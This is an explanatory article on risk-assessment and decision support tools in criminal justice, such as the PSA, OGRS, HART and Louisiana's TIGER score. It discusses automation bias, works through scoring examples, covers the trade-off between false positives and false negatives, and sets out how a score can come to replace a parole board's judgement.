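# Decision support systems in criminal justice and deference to algorithmic output

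## What decision support systems do in criminal justice, and the fear of dehumanised justice

A decision support system in criminal justice is software that gives an official a score, a recommendation or a draft, but formally leaves the decision to that official. Police forces, courts, prisons and parole boards use these systems to estimate, for example, how likely a person is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Many are simpler than the term "artificial intelligence" suggests. Probation staff in England and Wales have used a reoffending score since 1996, and it is calculated with logistic regression, a common statistical technique that turns a few facts about a person into a percentage.

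In law, the software seems only to advise and the official to decide, because a human still signs the decision. Whether this is how it works in practice is disputed. A judge might weigh the score against the rest of the file and reach her own conclusion, or she might copy the score onto the form, and an observer may be unable to tell which she did.

### From arrest to parole

No single country uses all of the following systems on one person, but a composite of English and American practice shows the stages at which such systems provide advice.

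If police have a security-camera picture of a burglar, they can run it through facial recognition software, which compares the face with a database and returns possible matches. The US Marshals Service uses one such product, Clearview AI. According to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, a news account of the Justice Department's 2025 list of its AI uses, the department treats a match as an "investigative lead" that officers must corroborate by other means before they act.

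After the match leads police to arrest a man, a custody officer decides what happens next. In Durham, in north-east England, that officer could consult the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which the local force developed with the University of Cambridge in 2015 and 2016. *Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System* (Veale, 2019), a report for the Law Society of England and Wales, the solicitors' professional body, explains that HART helped officers choose people for a programme that offered four months of structured help instead of prosecution. The programme made little sense for people who were unlikely to reoffend anyway, and it was dangerous to offer it to people who might go on to commit a robbery or a murder. Officers found it hard to identify the group in between. HART, which was trained on 104,000 past custody events, sorted people into low, moderate and high risk. If the arrest had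 been in Spain and for violence against a partner, police would have used VioGén, the national system for rating the risk that a violent partner or ex-partner will attack the same woman again.

If the case goes on, the prosecutor may also use software. Wroblewski (2026), in *AI in Criminal Justice*, mentions tools that manage the exchange of evidence and support charging decisions. At the bail hearing, many American judges see a score from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and record to estimate whether he will miss court or be arrested again.

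After a conviction in England or Wales, a probation officer may write a pre-sentence report for the court. The report includes a score from a newer version of the 1996 Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS), which uses age, gender and criminal history to calculate the probability of reoffending within two years. Some American courts instead receive a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a person's needs and risk of reoffending. Prison and probation agencies also use COMPAS.

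If a defendant is sentenced to prison, another system may help decide where he is housed. According to FedScoop, the US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses a tool named BRAVO to predict misconduct by new arrivals and assign them a security level. A second federal tool, PATTERN, estimates the risk of reoffending. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026), a study by Warren, Ballard and Anderson of the research organisation RAND, explains that the PATTERN score affects which programmes a prisoner is judged to need and whether he is eligible for a shorter sentence.

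English officials complete a longer assessment, OASys, at several points in a sentence, including when a prisoner is considered for parole. OASys adds facts about housing, work and attitudes, but it also includes the OGRS score, so the score used at sentencing also forms part of the parole assessment. OGRS also helps to determine how closely staff manage a person. There are seven tiers of management, and a score of 75% or more puts a person in the third-highest or above. Staff use their own judgement within that limit.

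### Following, agreeing and deferring

A risk assessment instrument is a formula that turns recorded facts about a defendant into an estimate of a future event. It produces only a score, given as a number or a band, so a policy has to set what action should follow. That action is the recommendation, such as release without conditions at a bail hearing. An override is a decision that departs from the score or the recommendation, as when a judge detains a defendant despite a recommendation to release him.

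Suppose that she releases him. Her decision matches the output, and the share of all cases in which this happens is the agreement rate. She may have read the file and reached the same conclusion independently, so a high agreement rate does not by itself show deference. Deference means following the output because the system produced it, when she would otherwise have decided differently or looked further. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without the checking that the case calls for. If she approves the output without adding any assessment of her own, she is rubber-stamping it.

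Decision replacement is at the far end, where the system's output determines the outcome, by rule or in practice, no matter who signs the decision. Lawyers draw the same boundary by asking for meaningful human involvement, which means that a decision counts as human only if a person was able and willing to change the outcome.

### How much of this there is

FedScoop counts 315 AI uses in the US Justice Department's inventory for 2025, up 31% on the year before. Two years earlier the department had reported four. Better record-keeping probably explains some of the increase, since Congress had already mandated the PATTERN score in 2018. The department rated 114 of the 315 uses as "high-impact", meaning that the AI serves as a basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights and safety.

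These totals are easy to overinterpret. Each entry is a use rather than a decision, so a proposed system counts the same as one that scores every federal prisoner. One high-impact entry is a Marshals Service proposal, still at the pre-deployment stage, to catch duplicate prisoner records with Amazon's face-matching software. Other entries concern legal research and project management. The inventory also covers only federal uses, while state and local officials handle most American arrests and bail hearings. Some of its labels are questionable too. FedScoop reports that the department lists PATTERN as "agentic" AI, a term for software that plans its own steps towards a goal. Warren and colleagues place PATTERN among rule-based or hybrid classification systems, and they know of no criminal justice tool that claims to be agentic.

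A taxonomy that RAND prepared for the Council on Criminal Justice in May 2026 divides the systems into five categories: risk assessment and prediction; surveillance, monitoring and identification; analysis and decision support; operations and case management; and training, treatment and services. RAND considers risk assessment and prediction the most mature and most widely deployed of the five.

They also record how much a human is involved in using each technology. Fully automated systems, such as licence-plate readers, act without anyone's approval. The second level, in which they include sentencing recommendations and prison classification, requires human review before anything happens. At the third level, "decision support only", the software supplies analysis for a person to consider, for instance about patterns in recorded crimes. The second and third levels are both decision support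 in the ordinary sense, because a person makes the final decision.

In describing how people use the output in practice, Warren and colleagues call individual risk scores "nominally advisory" and list the outputs of pretrial, reoffending and violence instruments as "treated as authoritative". Yet one of their key findings is that judges often treat algorithmic recommendations as advice and not as binding. These statements are in tension, and the taxonomy cannot settle which is closer to the truth, because Warren and colleagues rated what was likely given a tool's design and setting and did not count actual decisions.

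### Two forms of dehumanised justice

The worry that officials will stop making their own decisions predates the current wave of AI. The Law Society's commission on the subject, with Veale as lead author, held four public evidence sessions and interviewed more than 75 experts before reporting in 2019.

Veale distinguishes two aims institutions have for algorithms. The first is to automate routine tasks with uncontroversial results, such as filling in forms or finding records. The second is to augment decisions by supplying analysis that leads to outcomes the organisation could not have reached without it. A witness, Professor William Wong, hoped for a system in which "humans decide, and machines do the heavy lifting", which fits the first aim better than the second. A risk score that never changed anyone's mind would waste money, so a police force that buys one hopes its officers will sometimes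 decide differently because of it.

Durham's chief constable, Michael Barton, gave the commission a reason to want officers to follow HART. He said that custody officers tended to play safe and to rate people as riskier than the data might justify. If he was right, an officer who lowered a rating from "high" to "moderate" because of HART could be sparing someone a needless prosecution. Veale offers a more general argument for following such tools, which is that wide discretion leaves room for prejudice, while a shared tool might make treatment more consistent and give outsiders one place to look for unfairness, provided that they can inspect it.

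The fear of dehumanised justice that Veale describes has two forms, and neither is simply a fear of following the software. In one, a human hands responsibility over to a decision support system. In the other, the designers leave humans out from the start.

The second form was a remote prospect in 2019. Veale found nobody in the United Kingdom who was discussing the automation of criminal justice decisions in the foreseeable future. It is also easier to legislate against, and British and European law already restricted significant decisions that a machine makes alone. The first form can fall outside such a rule because a human is present. Veale gives the example of a police officer who carries out a stop-and-search that software has prompted. It was unclear under British law whether the officer's part in it meant that the decision was no longer solely automated.

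Barton's evidence bears on this first form. He told the commission that human decision makers may lack the confidence and the knowledge to question or override an algorithmic recommendation. An officer may suspect that the score is wrong but not dare to go against it, or may not know what would make it wrong. Veale adds that HART might play a larger role when no skilled custody officer was on shift, which is presumably when confidence and knowledge would be lowest.

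Barton's testimony carries some weight because he headed the force that built the tool, and Veale notes that the theme came up often in the evidence. But Barton spoke of what staff *may* lack, and he gave no figure for how often anyone deferred. The civil liberties group Liberty also told the commission that there was little evidence that humans can meaningfully intervene in algorithmic decisions at all, though a lack of evidence in 2019 does not show that they cannot.

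The commission also worried about officials who reject algorithmic output too readily. In Veale's account of automation bias, people may over-rely or under-rely on automated support "without due reason". A custody officer would under-rely on a system if he ignored a sound warning because he dislikes computers, and someone could later be harmed as a result. Adams Bhatti (2025), in *AI in our Justice System*, a report for the law reform charity JUSTICE, uses "automation bias" to mean over-reliance alone. She had directed the Law Society's commission, so the definition differed even between projects by the same person. One merit of the broader definition is that it treats the lack of a good reason as the fault, whether an official follows a score or rejects it.

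### The long arm of the algorithm

"The long arm of the law" is an old expression for the reach of the police. "The long arm of the algorithm" adapts it to describe an official who only carries out what the system has determined. This is the first form of dehumanised justice, in which a defendant might still see a judge in a courtroom, although the score had already determined nearly all of the judge's thinking.

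People who call this change "creeping" also claim that the power to decide passes from the official to the system without anyone enacting the transfer. If a parliament wanted a computer to set bail, it would vote on a bill, and someone could be held responsible for the result. In the creeping version, a police force introduces a tool as advice, and every policy document continues to describe it that way. Officers with too many cases find it quicker to agree with the tool. Recruits learn the job with the score already on the screen, and after some years few of them could manage without it. Veale raises a similar possibility when he asks what the system would fall back on in a breakdown if people's unaided skills had weakened. This is an account of what could happen, and whether it has happened must be shown separately for each place.

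The history of OGRS is a milder, documented case. Veale found no statute in England and Wales that explicitly required such scores. In 2004 a circular introduced a quick, same-day pre-sentence report for low-risk offenders, which then meant an OGRS score under 31% and no sign in a separate screening that the person might cause serious harm. By 2007 the threshold for "low risk" was 76%, and only people above it received the full OASys assessment before sentencing. A score meant to inform the court had come to determine how much other information the court received. Officials took each step deliberately, so this is not creep in the purest sense, but they did so through administrative guidance, and a defendant with a score of 60% got a less thorough assessment than he would have under the earlier threshold.

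Warren and colleagues describe a range of human oversight that runs from purely advisory use, through formal review with constrained discretion, to "de facto automated decision-making". A tool can move from one end of this range to the other without any change to its code or to the law. Veale wrote that if the nature of the justice system is to change, the change should be "a conscious one". A gradual creep towards automation does not meet that standard, even where it leads to better decisions. It also leaves very few records, so anyone who wants to know whether it has happened in a given court or police station has to examine the decisions made there.

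## How recorded facts become a score and a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the American bail tool, is a good example of how facts about a person become advice about him, because its formula is public. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American charity, developed the tool in 2013. According to the foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers went through pretrial records from about 300 jurisdictions and picked the nine facts that best predicted whether a released defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. Apart from age, they all concern the current charge or the defendant's record. The tool does not use race, sex or employment.

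### Scoring one defendant

The PSA gives three separate results. The first is a score for failure to appear, meaning that a defendant misses a hearing and the court responds with a warrant or something similar. The second is a score for new criminal arrest, which covers any arrest during pretrial release, even one by citation or summons. The third is a "violence flag", which marks people with a raised risk of arrest for a violent offence. The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national initiative that helps courts use the tool.

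| Recorded fact | Failure to appear | New criminal arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior violent convictions: one or two / three or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
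| Missed court in past two years: once / more often | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

Daniel, an invented defendant, is 21 and accused of stealing from a shop. He was already awaiting trial on another charge when police arrested him. He has one conviction, for a misdemeanour (a less serious offence), and he missed a court date last year. He has never been sentenced to jail.

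For failure to appear, Daniel gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing, for a total of 4. For new criminal arrest, he gets 2 for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanour and 1 for the missed hearing, for a total of 7. He has 2 points towards the violence flag.

The tool then converts the points to a scale from 1 to 6. For failure to appear, 3 or 4 points become a score of 4, so Daniel scores 4. For new criminal arrest, 7 or 8 points become a score of 5, so he scores 5. The violence flag requires at least 4 of 7 possible points, and he has fewer, so he is not flagged. The pending charge accounts for nearly half of his points for new arrest, although no court has convicted him of it.

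Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits officials from scoring by hand, to avoid human error, and requires a report that lists all nine facts next to the three results. But the arithmetic is easy enough to check on paper. The points seem to come from a logistic regression whose results the developers rounded to whole numbers, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment and judges.

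Most instruments in use are about this simple. COMPAS, whose owner publishes little about how it works, also seems to behave much like a sum of weighted facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real-world tool for courts or parole boards that used advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. (Durham's HART, a police tool, was outside their review.) Machine learning does best with rich data such as images or text, and a criminal record reduced to a few numbers contains much less information. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether machine learning predicts crime better than the older methods.

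### From a score to a release condition

Daniel's score of 5 for new criminal arrest can be turned into a probability only by counting how many earlier defendants with the same score were arrested. Montana Judicial Branch's *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) reports these rates for cases that closed between 2023 and 2025. Of the defendants who scored 5 for new arrest, 57% had no new arrest, so Daniel's forecast risk is 43%. Of the defendants who scored 4 for failure to appear, 70% had no warrant for missing court.

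The matrix then uses a grid to assign each pair of scores to one of three release levels. Daniel's scores put him at Level 2, which means court reminders and a check-in at least once a month.

An earlier edition, the Montana Pretrial Advisory Committee's *Montana Pretrial Release Guide* (2021), has the same release level in each cell of the grid as the later one, but quite different success rates. In the earlier edition, 67% of people with Daniel's new-arrest score stayed arrest-free, so his forecast risk would have been 33%. Those figures cover part of the pandemic, which may explain some of the gap. His forecast risk rose by ten percentage points between editions, but the recommendation stayed the same. This isn't necessarily a mistake. According to both editions, the conditions reflect how committee members chose to allocate the state's pretrial resources, and the members may have thought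 that a monthly check-in was still about right.

Other places attach different conditions to the same scores. The City of New Orleans' undated *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* has five levels, and the violence flag moves a defendant up by one. The rule was simpler in Dane County, Wisconsin, which hosted a trial of the PSA. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a framework that recommended a signature bond (a signed promise to return, with no payment) if both scores were below 5 and there was no violence flag, and cash bail otherwise. The table shows what Daniel would get in each place, and what would change if he were two years older or if his current charge were violent.

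| | Daniel, 21, accused of theft | The same, but aged 23 | The same, but accused of a violent offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | Level 2: monthly check-in | Level 2 | Level 2, but the judge may depart from it and require money |
| New Orleans | Level 4: release with intensive supervision | Level 4 | Level 5: detention hearing |
| Dane County | Cash bail | Signature bond | Cash bail |

At 23, Daniel would lose the two points for youth, and his new-arrest score would fall from 5 to 4. He would then sign for his release in Dane County instead of paying for it, but the lower score would make no difference in the other two places.

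New Orleans and Dane County used versions of what the PSA's early adopters called a Decision Making Framework, which could recommend detention or money bail. In 2018 the tool's owners replaced it with a Release Conditions Matrix, for use only after a judge has decided to release someone. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts to drop recommendations of detention or money bail, as well as automatic "bump-ups" for serious charges. It also advises against using red or orange in the grid, because those colours might alarm judges needlessly. Despite this guidance, Montana's 2026 matrix still automatically moves people accused of assaulting a partner up to Level 2.

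Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* recommends that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and others fill in the grid together, with a typical defendant in mind. A jurisdiction new to the PSA has to do this before it knows its own success rates. The guide calls the results "presumptive" conditions rather than "recommendations", and a judge may depart from them when she knows more about the case. But it also advises local policymakers to limit the kinds of case that qualify for exceptions, because too many exceptions would make decisions inconsistent again.

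### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Every grid and flag depends on a threshold, the score at which one category ends and the next begins. A false positive is someone the tool flags who would not have offended, and a false negative is someone it does not flag who does offend. If officials lower the threshold, they get more false positives and fewer false negatives, and raising it does the reverse.

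The trade-off is severe when the event is rare. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021), a defence of these tools, reports that police typically rearrest fewer than 1% to 3% of released defendants for a violent crime before trial. In Dane County the share was about 6%. Suppose a court releases 1,000 people and police later arrest 30 of them for violence. The figures below are invented, but a real tool could produce similar ones.

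| Threshold for the flag | People flagged | Flagged and later arrested for violence | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 18 | 282 | 12 |
| Middle | 150 | 12 | 138 | 18 |
| High | 50 | 6 | 44 | 24 |

Even with the high threshold, 44 of the 50 people labelled "high risk" are never arrested for violence. The label does carry some information, since the group's 12% arrest rate is four times the average. But a judge who expects a person labelled "high risk" to be arrested for violence will be wrong about seven times out of eight. Moving from the high threshold to the low one would identify 12 more of the people who are later arrested for violence, but it would also add 238 false positives, or about 20 for each of the 12.

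Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out correct, is a poor measure here. With the high threshold, the invented tool is correct for 932 people in 1,000. A useless tool that never flagged anyone would be correct for 970.

### How well the instruments predict

Researchers usually report a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the choice of threshold. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and an AUC of 1 means that every reoffender scored higher than every non-reoffender.

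*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 people.

The two reviews describe rather similar numbers very differently. Desmarais and Zottola's team call the pretrial results "good to excellent", while Fazel's team call the sentencing results "poor to moderate". Sonoma County's *Sonoma SB 36 County PSA Validation* (2023) sets out a common convention that counts an AUC of 0.71 or higher as excellent. But a tool with an AUC of 0.71 still ranks the wrong person higher in roughly 29 out of 100 pairs. The invented tool in the table above would have an AUC of about 0.68, near the middle of the pretrial range, so most of the people flagged by a "good" tool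 can be false positives.

A tool can also rank people well but be wrong about how risky they are. Doubling every predicted probability would not change the order of the defendants or the AUC. In a well-calibrated tool, about 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% go on to offend. Calibration matters a great deal to a judge who is deciding about one person rather than ranking many, yet only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed reported calibration. Both concerned Static-99, a tool for sexual offending, and in one the tool predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were.

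Other weaknesses in the evidence make the AUC figures less reliable. Fazel and colleagues found that small studies, and studies co-written by a tool's developers, tended to overestimate performance. They found no eligible study of OASys, the English assessment, by anyone except its developers. Performance also varies from place to place. In *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, Severson and Ferguson tested the PSA on 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico and got AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69. The PSA's violence flag performed poorly for Black defendants.

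Researchers mostly judge whether the tools' predictions are correct by checking them against arrests or convictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes never reach the records, and that how many do depends partly on police resources. They put more trust in results for missed court dates, which courts record themselves.

### What the formula leaves out

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use the following notation to compare a tool with a judge. *X* stands for the recorded facts, such as age and prior convictions. *U* stands for facts about the case that are not in the tool's data, and *ε* (epsilon) for noise, meaning cues that influence a person but carry little or no information about risk. The tool's prediction is *f(X)*, a function of the recorded facts alone. The judge's prediction is *g(X, U, ε)*, because she has the same record and everything else in the courtroom.

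In Daniel's case, *X* is the list of facts that gave him his points. If he missed last year's hearing because he was in hospital and the court issued a warrant, he gets the same points as someone who ran away, and the reason for his absence belongs to *U*. Most of what makes one offence worse than another also belongs to *U*, because the PSA records only whether the current charge is violent. A 30-year-old with no record who is accused of a very serious violent offence would get the lowest score on both scales and no violence flag. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research gives much the same example in its guide as a reason for local policymakers to consider extra guidance on serious charges.

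The judge's tiredness, or her dislike of the way Daniel slouches, is noise (*ε*). A formula has the advantage here because it gives two people with the same record the same score at any time of day. The judge, however, takes in *U* and *ε* together. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list expressions of remorse under *U* and demeanour under noise, but a judge often has to infer remorse from demeanour, so she may not know which she is responding to. She could override the score because of a fact the tool lacked or because of a slouch. The notation also covers only prediction, and the judge may weigh other things, such as deterrence or, at sentencing, what punishment the crime deserves.

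### Value choices in the advice

Officials cannot set a threshold from a forecast alone. Suppose a county's officials consider a violent crime by a released defendant nine times as bad as detaining someone harmless. For a person whose probability of violence is *p*, the expected harm is then 9*p* from release and 1 − *p* from detention, if detention prevents the crime entirely. Detention does less expected harm only when *p* is above 10%. If the officials had said four times as bad, the threshold would be 20%. The 50 people with the highest scores in the invented table have a 12% rate of violent arrest, so they are above the first threshold but below the second. More data would make the 12% estimate more precise, but it would not show whether nine or four is the right number.

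When Ben-Michael and colleagues used data from Dane County to look for a better rule for the violence flag, the result depended on the cost they assigned to a new violent crime. With a low enough cost, they could safely classify more people as lower risk than the PSA does, but with a high cost, their method kept the existing rule. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2022), Imai, Jiang and colleagues similarly concluded from the county's preliminary data that the recommendations might be needlessly severe unless the cost of a new crime is high enough.

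Choices like these are easy to mistake for technical ones. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, argue that developers of criminal justice tools make decisions with constitutional consequences, and that these decisions often become hard to see once the tool is built. The PSA is more open than most because its points and cut-offs are public. But a judge who reads "Level 2" can learn from the published grid only where the committee drew its lines, not how its members weighed a missed hearing against a month of supervision.

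Judges also make value choices without a tool. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin point out that a judge typically has a few minutes to review a case, and they argue that a published set of weights is clearer and fairer than whatever she would otherwise apply. This is a good argument for publishing the weights, and perhaps for using them, but the value choices in them would still be someone else's. If a judge in Dane County had deferred to the recommendation of cash bail for Daniel, she would have accepted a forecast about people with records like his. She would also have accepted other people's decisions that an unproven charge should add three points to his score, that a score of 5 is too high for a signature bond, and that cash bail is the right response. A validation study could give her grounds to trust the forecast, but she would need separate reasons to agree with those decisions.

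## Where decision support ends and decision replacement begins

How strongly a risk assessment instrument's output binds a judge or parole board depends less on the formula than on the rules and habits governing its use. The judge in Dane County could have rejected the recommendation of cash bail for Daniel, but Louisiana law forbids a parole board to release a prisoner whose risk score is "moderate".

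### Five degrees of bindingness

In the weakest form of decision support, a score is one piece of information among others, and the official may give it a lot of weight or none. Some American judges use COMPAS scores roughly this way at sentencing. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed this in *State v. Loomis* (2016), as long as the score did not determine the sentence.

A recommendation constrains an official a little more, because it names an action the official has to accept or reject. Montana's prisons use one to choose a prisoner's custody level, which determines how closely staff supervise that prisoner. The Montana Department of Corrections policy *Offender Classification System* (1997, last revised 2024) defines the scoring system as a way to "recommend" that level.

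A default applies unless the official gives reasons for departing from it. In Utah's prisons, the score designates a custody level. Staff can accept that level just by signing, but to choose another they need a legitimate reason, such as security, and the Utah Department of Corrections requires them to justify the choice in writing.

A score comes closer to replacing a decision when it rules out an option. In England and Wales, for example, a high OGRS score rules out the lower tiers of management, and staff choose among the rest.

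Decision replacement is strongest when an outcome follows automatically from the output. Under the First Step Act, the 2018 law that required the PATTERN score, federal prisoners earn days of credit for taking part in approved programmes. Those with a minimum or low risk rating earn extra days if the rating has not risen over two assessments. Staff must record the rating and the attendance, but nobody decides whether a particular prisoner deserves the extra days.

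The scale measures only how tightly the *score* binds officials, and other things may bind them too. The Alabama Department of Corrections' *Classification Manual Male* (2026) distinguishes discretionary overrides, in which staff use professional judgement to change a prisoner's scored custody level, from mandatory overrides, in which policy requires the change. An official making a mandatory override departs from the score but has no more freedom than if she had been obliged to follow it, so an override is not always evidence that she used her own judgement.

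### The fixed-output test

One way to test whether a system still supports a decision or has replaced it is to hold the system's output fixed and vary the other facts of the case. If no realistic change to those facts would change the decision, the system is making the decision rather than supporting it.

As before, *U* stands for the facts missing from the tool's data. If *s* is the tool's output, the official's decision is *d(s, U)*. The system has replaced the official for a particular value of *s* if *d(s, U)* is the same for every realistic *U*. The condition covers only realistic facts because almost any rule has some conceivable exception. A board might release anyone with a week to live, but if that were its only exception, the score would still determine the decision in nearly every case.

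Two hypothetical prisoners, Ruben and Carl, both have a "moderate" score. The formula uses the same facts for each: a first arrest at 17, little work history and one revoked parole. Ruben has finished drug treatment, has had no disciplinary offence for six years, and has a job and a room waiting for him. Carl has refused treatment, attacked another prisoner last spring and has nowhere to live. Four hypothetical parole boards consider their cases.

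| Parole board | Ruben | Carl | Could other facts lead to Ruben's release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the score as information | Released | Refused | They already have |
| Must by law refuse anyone rated "moderate" | Refused | Refused | No |
| May release people rated "moderate", but never does | Refused | Refused | No |
| Reads both files and finds neither man ready | Refused | Refused | Yes, if he does well in a trial period of day release |

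The last three boards reach the same decisions, but the system decides only for the second and third. The fourth board did consider Ruben's case, even if it was too cautious. An observer could not tell these three boards apart by outcomes alone, and would have to know what each would have done if the facts had been different.

To show that the system is responsible, one also has to change the output while holding the facts fixed, and find that the decision changes. Suppose that a fifth board refuses everybody, whatever the score. No change in Ruben's circumstances would help him there, but the software would not have made the decision, because a "low" score would not have helped him either.

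The test also can't show how much a score influences decisions, because it gives only a yes or no answer. A board that released only one in a thousand prisoners with moderate scores, and only after extraordinary reform, would count as still making its own decisions. For most of these prisoners, it would hardly differ from a board that released none of them.

### Replacement by rule and replacement in practice

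The second board in the table shows replacement by rule. Anyone can read the rule, and the legislators who passed it can repeal it. The third board shows replacement in practice. Its members have the power to release Ruben but do not use it, so checking the statute would not reveal the problem. Some laws forbid officials to rely on a score alone, but such a ban is much harder to enforce against a habit than against a written rule.

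The third board at least gives Ruben a hearing, where he can tell its members about his six clean years and may change one member's mind. Under the second board he has nobody to persuade. But replacement in practice can vary from one official to the next, so his chances may depend on who hears his case.

A high rate of agreement between officials and a tool cannot prove that the tool has replaced their decisions in practice, or that they defer to it. Spanish police seldom use their power to raise VioGén's risk rating, but that may be because they usually think the rating is right.

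### Louisiana's TIGER score

Louisiana's parole rules have covered most of the range between decision support and decision replacement, largely through legislation. The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.21* set up a pilot, due to end in April 1995 unless legislators extended it, in which the parole board would use a risk score. *RS 15:574.2*, the statute that now governs the board, required the prisons department to plan by 2012 for a tool that the board could have "for consideration and use" in its decisions. Under that wording, which is still in the statute, the tool provides one piece of information among others.

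The current tool is TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), which ProPublica and Verite News, a New Orleans newsroom, investigated in April 2025. The department built it with researchers at Louisiana State University, under a federal initiative to reduce prison populations. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, said the idea was to find the prisoners most likely to reoffend and give them counselling, therapy and job training. The formula uses facts such as a person's crimes, age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole revocations, but doesn't include anything he has done in prison to rehabilitate himself.

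Officials began using TIGER in parole decisions in 2018, when a low risk rating already had some legal force. The Louisiana Legislature's *2017 Louisiana Laws* (2017) made a low rating a condition on one route to parole eligibility. A prisoner who had a low rating and met several other conditions also needed only two votes from a three-member panel to win parole, while anyone else needed all three.

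The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) turned this advantage into a requirement. The board may now grant parole only if its vote is unanimous and the prisoner has a low-risk designation from "a validated risk assessment instrument". The change took effect on 1 August 2024, according to the official summary (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)*, 2024). A companion law abolished parole, with some exceptions, for offences committed from that date on (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)*, 2024), so the risk condition mainly affects people who offended earlier.

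The statute sets four conditions for parole eligibility besides the score, so ProPublica's description of the score as the sole measure is not quite right. A prisoner must have gone three years without a major disciplinary offence, and must have completed pre-release classes where his prison offers them, any drug treatment that applies to him, and a course such as literacy or job skills. He can work towards all four of these but can do little to change a score based on his past.

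The statute leaves the choice of instrument to the head of the prisons department and does not name TIGER. The department head could presumably change which prisoners qualify, without a vote by legislators, by approving a different tool or a different cut-off for "low". When ProPublica reported, about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole.

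One of them was Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 who uses a wheelchair and was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and his disciplinary record was clean. The board was due to hear his case in September 2024. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to him that his moderate score had made him ineligible. An important reason for the score was that he had broken his parole decades earlier by drinking and staying out after curfew.

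Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER score and a similar criminal history, but his hearing took place in 2021. The prison's warden told the board that Allen had worked hard to overcome his addictions and had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member, Alvin Roche', asked whether the instrument might be wrong about him. Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

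Of the cases reported, these two come closest to the test with Ruben and Carl. In 2021 a person with a moderate score could still be released if the other facts were good enough. After August 2024 no such facts could have helped Alexander. The old board never heard his case, so we don't know whether it would have released him. Allen's success doesn't show that his score was inaccurate, because many people with a moderate risk of reoffending do not reoffend.

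The statute prevents the board from granting parole but does not forbid a hearing. Still, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings between August and mid-December 2024 because of prisoners' scores. Even when a hearing cannot end in release, an official can use it to question a prisoner's score, as Roche' did with Allen's. Prisoners whose hearings are cancelled lose that chance.

The score replaces the board's decision only when it is moderate or high, which makes refusal certain. The board still decides cases with low scores, and it may well refuse them. Ray Soileau presumably had a low score, because he got a hearing in August 2025. He had the support of his mother, who was the victim of his crime, and of the local assistant police chief. Four of the five members on his panel voted to release him, but he stayed in prison because the fifth voted no.

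Some members seem to have let the score replace their own judgment before the rule was in place. Former members told ProPublica that certain colleagues had refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score, even when the law allowed it. Others did not treat the score as decisive. Tony Marabella, a former judge who served until 2024, said he cared more about what a prisoner had accomplished.

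Under the old voting rule, even a few members with a fixed policy could have had a large effect. A prisoner with a moderate score needed all three votes, and the board assigns its seven members to panels at random. If just one member always refused such prisoners, that member would have been on 43% of the panels. If two did, at least one of them would have been on 71%. Most prisoners with a moderate score would then have had no chance of release, although most of the board was willing to consider them. (ProPublica does not report how many members had such a policy.)

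Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, defended the change on grounds of efficiency, saying that unrealistic petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. ProPublica replied that the number of cases the board heard had fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. This weakens his argument but does not refute it, because a board can hear fewer cases and still have a long queue. A fixed rule also has the advantage of treating two people with the same score alike, whichever board members they would have faced.

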